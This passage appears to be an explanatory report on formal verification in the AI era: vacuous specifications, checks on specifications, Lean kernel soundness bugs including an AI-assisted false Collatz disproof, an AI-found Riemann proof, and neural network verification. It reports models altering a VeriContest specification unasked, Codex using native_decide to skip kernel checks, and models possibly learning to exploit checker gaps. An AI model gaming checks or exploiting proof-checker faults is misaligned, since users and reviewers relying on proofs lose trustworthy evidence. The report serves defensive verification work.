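Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single success rate mixes up three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Do the program's postconditions refer to the written specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

They tested two systems, both running on Claude Opus 4.7. One was a reconstruction of a published system by Li and colleagues, in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. The researchers ran it ten times on each of the 164 exercises in HumanEval, a well-known set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9 per cent had one that mentioned a definition from the specification. On two other sets of exercises, the share with such a postcondition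 was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

So for most of these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that the code would finish without certain run-time errors. The likely cause is the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the published system. Its worked example has no postcondition, and it puts the expected answers in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the code did work, but the evidence for that came from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6 per cent of the attempts passed.

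The figure of 1.9 per cent is too low, because the researchers' check looks only for names defined in the specification. It therefore rejects a good postcondition such as "r == 2 * x" if the programmer wrote it out directly. But counting every postcondition would raise the figure only to 5.3 per cent.

The other system, the researchers' own, rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. They tried it on two sets of problems in Rust. On one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) failed tests that the system had not been given. On the other, VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed. Bad specifications are the obvious explanation, but the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also have caused failures.

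The remaining 1,316 LeetCode programs had a valid proof and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to the specifications of these programs, and only 535 (41 per cent) passed. A proof based on a specification that failed would offer little protection if someone later changed the code and introduced a bug. The results come from a single model, and another might do better or worse.

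### Which checks catch which faults

Contradictions are the easiest fault to catch by machine. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x and Q(x, y) for the postcondition on an output y. The author of the specification has to prove two things:

∃x P(x)

∀x (P(x) → ∃y Q(x, y))

In words, at least one input meets the precondition, and every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. A single example establishes the first claim, and anyone looking for one for 3ˣ = 5 in the natural numbers would quickly see that none exists. Vero's audit, which lets agents prove that a specification is impossible, works on the same principle. However, the sorting specification that accepts an empty list passes both tests, so detecting weak specifications requires a different check.

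One such check is to break the code on purpose, which programmers call mutation. They might reverse a comparison or replace the whole body of Sort with "b := []", then run the verifier again. If it still accepts the program, the specification doesn't constrain the part they changed. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping equal numbers in a sorting program, and the verifier should accept them. A rejection may only mean that the old proof doesn't fit the new code, when a different proof would work. DeepMind's agents ruled this out in their test with Signal's two old bugs by proving that the faulty programs violated the theorems.

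Another approach is to test the specification on examples of correct and incorrect outputs. Xie and colleagues generated plausible incorrect outputs for VeriContest by having a language model write five flawed versions of each program, making further small changes automatically and collecting the wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions among the 1,006 problems, even though experts had reviewed the specifications. One problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number was absent. The specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least zero, so it accepted the positions −9 and −8.

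Asking another AI model whether a specification looks right takes less work but is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

Many systems run continuously and never return a final answer that could serve as an example. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) discusses grading a specification against traces, which are records of what the running system did. The two don't match if the system did something the specification forbids. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which a model wrote a specification of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The specification stored the votes a server had received as a set, which kept old votes alongside new ones, while the real code overwrites a vote when a newer one arrives. They report that specifications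 by leading models scored nearly 100 per cent on grammar in this kind of test but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

Traces show what a system does, which may not be what it should do. A specification adjusted until it fits the traces could define a bug as correct behaviour.

Researchers can also have two people or models formalise the same description separately, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. A failure often reveals an ambiguity, such as whether a "sorted" list may contain duplicates. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude on CLEVER, a set of Lean problems with reference specifications. They considered Claude's specifications arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but only 81.3 per cent also passed the benchmark's test of equivalence with the reference. A strict comparison can therefore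 raise many false alarms. It can also miss real faults, since two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

These checks would catch the address book that puts "Zoe" before "adam" only if somebody thought to include a suitable example. The main remedy for irrelevant properties and missing hazards is review by people who know what the software is for. Experts miss things too, as the 60 incomplete postconditions show. Succinct found most of the problems in its definitions and theorems only after building a special tool for reviewing them.

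Reviewers also have to compare documents when no proof shows that they match. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a reply. The system exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers do not promise that all three match. People still have to read the Lean statements, though the developers released a visualiser to help.

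### Should AI systems write specifications?

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who automate specifications with AI may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. They have unusual authority on the subject because the leaders of the seL4 verification founded Proofcraft, as Brecknell notes in *Thank you Proofcraft, silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2026*. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, finds in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that AI systems specify obvious properties but miss subtle ones, such as those concerning failures that arise when several things happen at once or when the damage occurs several steps after its cause. Wayne thinks these subtle properties are the ones that make the effort worthwhile.

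Results from Anthropic support the idea that models have trouble working out unstated rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. With ordinary code review, supplying the rule raised the number found from 11 to 20. The gap is large, although these were not machine-checked proofs and the rule itself may have hinted at where to look.

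On the other side, Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, let AI agents write and verify security software, including post-quantum cryptography, and relied on the prover to check whether the code was correct. Supporters of AI-written specifications answer the warnings by arguing that people have to review something, and a short specification is easier to read than long code. People can also correct a draft that they would never have written from scratch. DeepMind's specifications for Signal came about this way.

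Developers can also start from rules that people have already written down as tests. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the start-up Theorem describe proving security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs, into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under certain conditions. This avoids guessing what the developers wanted, but not crashing is a modest requirement, which even an image decoder that always produced a blank picture could meet.

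Richer tests are harder to convert into specifications. For *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 11,039 tests from Python projects, each of which checks a general rule on many inputs. They automatically translated 25 per cent of the tests into Lean specifications.

The dispute is partly about what people want from the result. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalise one of the company's own software kits and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs. An unreviewed specification is good enough for that purpose, because programmers can confirm each bug in the real code. If the model finds no bugs, however, an unreviewed specification gives them little reason to believe that there are none. (Almost everyone in this argument sells something, whether expert verification, testing or AI systems.)

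### How short are specifications?

Whether review is practical depends on how long the specifications are, and some are very short. VentureBeat reports that Theorem used AI to translate 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The single requirement of equivalence covers all of them. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that one specification generator for each type of task would let checking grow without extra human effort. But equivalence only shows that the new version is as good as the old one, and most new software has no old version.

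The simplest abstract specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines by one count, roughly a third as many as the C code but still the length of a short book. In VeriContest, the longest specification has 220 lines and the longest program has 334. Vero has three to four specifications per function. DeepMind's reviewers had to trust 26,000 lines, including the model of the processor.

Some specifications are longer than the code they describe. VentureBeat mentions a company that turned a 1,500-page specification into 16,000 lines of code, or about 11 lines per page. That specification was presumably written for people to read, but a formal version would have to cover the same requirements.

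A specification tends to be short when the desired result is simple and the method of getting it is complicated. This is true of sorting, compilers and much of cryptography, which helps explain why researchers have had their best results there. But the specification for software that calculates income tax is the tax law, with every exemption and threshold, and reviewing a formal version of it could take as long as reviewing the program.

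## Can the proof checker and the machine beneath it be trusted?

Reviewers who accept a specification still rely on the program that checked the proof and on the computer that runs the finished software. Below a proof lie these layers, in order:

| Layer | What it does | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Sets the axioms and rules of reasoning | Make every statement provable, including false ones |
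| Kernel | Checks each proof against the rules | Accept an invalid proof |
| Translation | Turns the program's code into a definition the prover can reason about | Produce a true theorem about a different program |
| Compiler | Turns source code into machine code | Make the program do something its source code does not |
| Runtime library | Manages memory and supplies basic operations | Corrupt the program's data or crash it |
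| Operating system | Loads the program and shares out memory | Load the wrong program or alter its memory |
| Processor | Carries out the instructions | Compute a wrong result or leak a secret |

The last four layers affect both the verified program and the proof checker, because the checker is also a compiled program that runs on a computer. Some projects avoid relying on one of the layers. For instance, DeepMind's proofs about Signal concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler, but people have to trust a model of the processor instead.

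Specialists worry least about the logic. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean that this extended set theory is inconsistent too, which would be major news throughout mathematics.

The kernel is more exposed. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university teaching page, explains that the kernel catches mistakes made by the programs that search for proofs. However, nothing inside Lean catches a bug in the kernel itself.

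### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. From 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with the help of AI, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted the file, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

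The disproof was invalid. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a missing check in the kernel. In Lean, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof is a value of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the value has the type its author claims. The bug concerned types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a type in a simpler form, and in unusual cases the rewriting dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. An author could hide an invalid expression in that part and then prove any statement, even a false one.

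Ordinary Lean files cannot trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same expressions. To trigger it, someone has to write a program that passes the definition straight to the kernel.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

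Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file exploited both bugs. It used the place that Lean's kernel never inspected to hold an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

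Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticises Lean's design after the episode but concedes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### More bugs, found with AI

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug three days before Kumar published his file. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

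In September the developers closed three more routes to a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean (2026) gives the details:

- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal. If A matched B and B matched C, the record treated A and C as equal too, although the kernel's own test might not have matched them. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier questions, and a carefully built input could turn this into a contradiction.
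- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a logical statement, it treated it as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. This switched off a safeguard.
- The runtime library counts how many parts of a program are using each object, so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its maximum, make Lean free memory that was still in use, and eventually obtain a "proof" of a falsehood.

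The last of these was a fault well below the kernel, but it still produced a false theorem. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter little to mathematicians checking their own proofs but do matter to anyone checking a stranger's.

Lean is not an isolated case. People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert.

An invalid proof can also appear to pass when the kernel has worked correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof beside check marks that suggest Lean accepted it. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. The security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review.

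In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and reviewed the July fix, recalls that very few soundness bugs were found in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. He also reports that he has never seen an AI agent respond to a hard theorem by looking for a kernel bug unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring, but models have taken other shortcuts that nobody asked for, such as altering the specification in VeriContest.

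### Checking a stranger's proof

Lean's developers have added safeguards to its kernel. Since September, the kernel has type-checked some of the definitions it generates for its own use. Lean also rejects old versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because their bugs could in rare cases cause it to accept false results. Users can take further precautions with proofs from untrusted sources.

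Anyone relying on a proof can start by comparing its theorem with the one they asked for and listing the axioms it depends on. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, stresses that a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. The service's checker rejects unfinished proofs, altered statements and any axiom other than three from Lean's standard library.

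They can also check the proof in a clean process. A Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and a hostile program could tamper with the kernel's memory. Lean can export the proof as a list of definitions and proofs with no code to execute, which a fresh copy of the kernel can then replay. This defeats attacks like the one Hulin found. But according to Lean, some other kernel bugs still take effect after export, because a fresh copy of the same kernel makes the same mistake. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that, for one of the September bugs, the affected kernels rebuilt the same faulty definition on replay, while kernels that independently constructed the definition rejected the file.

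Strict checking is slow. On 1,000 real requests, Xin and colleagues' checker was 99 times faster at the median than comparator, largely because it doesn't replay every definition. It can therefore miss definitions that a malicious file has added without the kernel checking them. Xin and colleagues think this is rarely a problem for AI-written proofs, but a model in training could learn to exploit the gap if it happened to find it.

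### Why use more than one checker?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept the same invalid proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In practice, some faults in different checkers are related. The checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its code for handling such types was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda is an independent implementation, but it also accepted a bogus proof based on one of the September bugs, according to Lean.

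The calculation also assumes that invalid proofs arise by accident, but an adversary can search for a proof that fools both checkers. If it takes 100 hours to find a fault in each, finding both takes 200 hours, plus some time to combine them in one file, as Kumar's file did. Adding a checker therefore multiplies the odds against an accident but only adds to an adversary's work. Extra checkers are still worth having, and Lean's developers encourage people to write more. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them. However, an AI system that finds faults easily could find one in every checker that a user is likely to run.

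It could not do this to a checker without faults, so researchers have tried to prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself, which lets researchers state and prove theorems about it. The checker ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one, and the work exposed a soundness bug. The full proof of the checker's correctness was still unpublished in early December 2026.

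Breitner did not want to wait, so in July 2026 he asked Claude to help him build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. The checker handled a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it. He then created con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement.

That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Another checker had to check the proof about con-leche. Lean also compiles con-leche, so Lean's compiler and runtime library must still be trusted, and the September bug in the memory counter was in that library.

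### Seventeen million lines that nobody can read

Con-leche was new when it faced its most prominent test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

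Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns it one there. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point from the hypothesis.

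An expert can review that statement in minutes, but the proof has about 17 million lines and would take 197 days to read at one line a second without stopping. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Referees of an ordinary proof can notice an error that its author missed, but in this case nearly all the evidence came from proof checkers.

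A successful compilation would not have been enough. Alpöge's files use Lean 4.33.1, the same version that appeared to accept the nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, for these reasons:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
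- Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the files was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's official kernel and several other checkers had accepted the inert export. They included con-leche and con-ron, which also has a proof of soundness.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of his own checks at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in about three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted every file, though five needed a higher step limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof, so Sutherland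 used a newer con-leche. Some of his slower checks were still running on 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*.

A false proof would have to exploit faults in all of these checkers, including con-leche, to pass them. That is much harder than what Kumar's file did, so an error in the proof is very unlikely.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining the proof's methods to other mathematicians.

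Few software proofs will attract this kind of attention. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture is bound to make people suspicious, and volunteers with powerful computers will check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI agent proves that a file decoder has no memory errors, the result is what everyone expected, so people may not look any further. Companies that rely on such proofs would need to run the strict checks routinely.

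### Bugs next to the proved code

In April 2026, three months before he reported the Collatz bug, Gopinathan wrote about testing lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs of correctness. With Claude's help, he ran it on large numbers of generated inputs and found two bugs. One, in the code that reads archive files, let an attacker crash the program by making it run out of memory. That code had no specification, so nobody had proved anything about it. The other was a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a bug to take control of a machine. The overflow was in Lean's runtime library, which every compiled Lean program uses.

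He found no bug in the proved code, so some readers objected that his article made the proof sound faulty. Others replied that users run the whole program and do not care which part lets an attacker in. Both are right, but a developer who advertises a "verified" program is speaking to users and ought to tell them which parts the proof leaves out.

A similar argument broke out over libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from CE Labs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

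Faults in the runtime library can also affect people who only want to prove theorems. In a reply to regehr (2026), a social-media post that links to Gopinathan's article, a commenter describes asking the AI tool Codex to prove a standard theorem. Codex used "native_decide", a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check it, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime library. Xin and colleagues' checker rejects proofs that use this command.

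### Timing leaks and faulty processors

Timing leaks, like the one in the simple RSA program, can survive a proof that the code returns the right answer. Suppose a server protects a message with a 16-byte authentication tag, which only someone with the secret key can compute. To check a tag that arrives with a message, the server runs this code:

```
for i in 0..16 {
    if received[i] != correct[i] { return false; }
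}
return true;
```

The code returns "true" exactly when the two tags are equal, so it meets the obvious specification. But it stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker can send a forged message with each of the 256 possible first bytes and see which one takes slightly longer to fail, then do the same for the second byte, and so on. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. (Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times.)

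The remedy is to compare all 16 bytes every time. Researchers can prove that source code never uses a secret to choose a branch, as they did for HACL\*, but a compiler may add such a branch. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the security company PQShield found that the Clang compiler, with certain settings, turned branch-free source code for ML-KEM into machine code that branched on a secret bit. Even CompCert's original theorem would not rule this out, because it covers a program's results and not its timing.

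Processors can also leak secrets. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small fast memory. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, recover secrets by timing memory reads to find out which data is in the cache. A model that describes only what each instruction does to registers and main memory, like DeepMind's model of Arm processors, leaves out the cache, so proofs based on it can't rule out these attacks.

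A processor can also give wrong answers. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, because a table inside it lacked a few entries. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Every chip of that design had the same fault, so repeating the calculation on another one would have given the same wrong answer.

Other faults affect single chips. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally computed wrong results without warning. Such faults pose little danger to a proof, because people can check it again on a different machine. They are harder to deal with in a program already in use. One of Google's faulty cores made matching mistakes when encrypting and decrypting data with AES, so it could decrypt its own data correctly, but any other machine that tried got gibberish.

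## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

The proofs described so far concern ordinary programs, and the software that runs a neural network is an ordinary program. A proof about that software could establish that it multiplies and adds the model's numbers correctly, but not that the model recognises a stop sign or refuses to help build a bomb. Those behaviours depend on the numbers themselves, which training determines.

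The arithmetic is simple. Each unit of the network, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the total z through a function, often this one:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can work out exactly what the network does with a given input. But nobody chose those weights for a reason that a proof could use, whereas the programmer who wrote Largest knew why each line was there and could give Dafny an invariant. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmless answer" from a chatbot either, so there is no specification to prove that the chatbot meets.

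A specification is easier to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a much-studied set of 45 small networks, gives aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Researchers try to prove, for example, that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

### Robustness around one input

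Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a cat", so for images researchers usually prove something more modest. Attackers can often make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Local robustness* at an input x means that no such change works:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is 1/255, each colour value of each pixel may change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The formula doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that gives every picture the same label satisfies it.

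A tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants, far too many to test. A proof has to deal with all of them together, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

Suppose the label is "stop" if y is positive and "go" otherwise. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 0.3, so the label is "stop". With ε = 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. The network is robust there if y stays positive for all these inputs.

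The method that requires the least computation, *interval bounds*, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and so do h₁ and h₂. The lowest value of y is then 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. This range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't prove anything about the label.

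The range is correct but too wide. h₁ is 0.8 only when x₁ is 0.9, and h₂ is 1.2 only when x₁ is 1.1, so the two values can't occur together, but the interval calculation allows them to. An exact calculation avoids this by keeping both in terms of x₁ and x₂. Neither total is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 = 2x₂ + 0.3. This lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the label is always "stop".

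According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods that overestimate ranges can fail on easy problems in this way but work well in practice. Tools improve on plain intervals in two main ways.

One is *branching*, or splitting the problem into cases. If a tool cuts the range of x₁ into quarters, the first runs from 0.9 to 0.95. Both totals then lie between 0.8 and 1.05, so y is at least 0.8 − 1.05 + 0.3 = 0.05. The other quarters give the same lower bound, so the proof is complete. The tool has to choose its cuts well. Cutting the range of x₂ instead would fail even with a thousand pieces, because the piece starting at −0.1 would still give y a lower bound of −0.1.

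The other way is to use a tighter *relaxation*, a simplified description that still includes everything the network can do. Instead of two numbers, the tool stores a formula for each neuron, such as h₁ = x₁ + x₂, so x₁ cancels when it subtracts h₂. This is exact as long as each neuron's total keeps the same sign. If a total z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, no single straight line matches ReLU, and the tool has to enclose it between lines:

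ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

At z = 0 the upper line allows 0.5, although the true value is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer. The tool can remove a neuron's error by splitting the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0, because ReLU is a straight line in each. But splitting on 50 neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵. The best tools therefore compute bounds first and split only the cases that the bounds don't settle.

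### Why no method is always fast

Better engineering will probably never remove this explosion completely. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built like this. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether any choice of values meets them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and the neuron

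ReLU(c − a − b)

gives 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network with one such neuron for each condition can output 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every condition holds. (Further neurons rule out inputs such as 0.5.) A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach 1 would solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which would settle the P versus NP question.

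This result is about the worst case. Many networks that people want to verify are easier, though how much easier has to be measured by experiment.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their tools every year on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In July 2026 the organisers ranked 13 tools, up from seven a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

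The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear formulas with branching and runs on graphics processors. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois leads the team behind it. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the team had won four years running by 2024. It won again in each of the next two years.

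The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. (Bak is also one of the authors of the competition report and proposed several of the benchmarks.)

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A controlled system that starts in a safe region stays there |
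| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about collision advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | A generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

The table lists the tasks the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved them. The number of inputs matters as well as the size of the network. The image generators have only five inputs, while VGG16 has 150,528. Only 18 tasks used VGG16, so the winner's 94 per cent does not show how well it handles networks of that size. VGG16 has about as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the largest published language models have thousands of times more.

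Another part of the report covers networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with methods designed to make verification easier. He tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured their *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and that a verifier also proves robust. With changes of up to 2/255, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. For a network trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 per cent of these pictures correctly, so provable robustness still requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

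Verification can also be too slow to show which network is better. A wider version of the first network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of the pictures, against 6.6 per cent for the original. If all those pictures were robust, the wider network's accuracy would be higher, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6 per cent.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

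Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Ladner and colleagues list no errors for vibecheck, which is impressive for a program written mostly by an AI system. But under the competition's rules, a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers want to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, as with the logic puzzles. In the longer term they hope to require proofs that a separate program can check, which Lean users already have.

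Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds after each step. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, so a network's output can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the specification exactly, on a fixed version of the software, to overturn another tool's proof. A proof about exact numbers may still fail for an input very close to the boundary between two labels.

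Each proof also covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies after further training. It doesn't show whether a company used those weights to produce a given answer, but cryptography can help check that.

### Guarantees with a small chance of error

*Randomised smoothing* works without examining the network's internals. To label a picture, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that a label with a large majority before the change must still get a majority after it.

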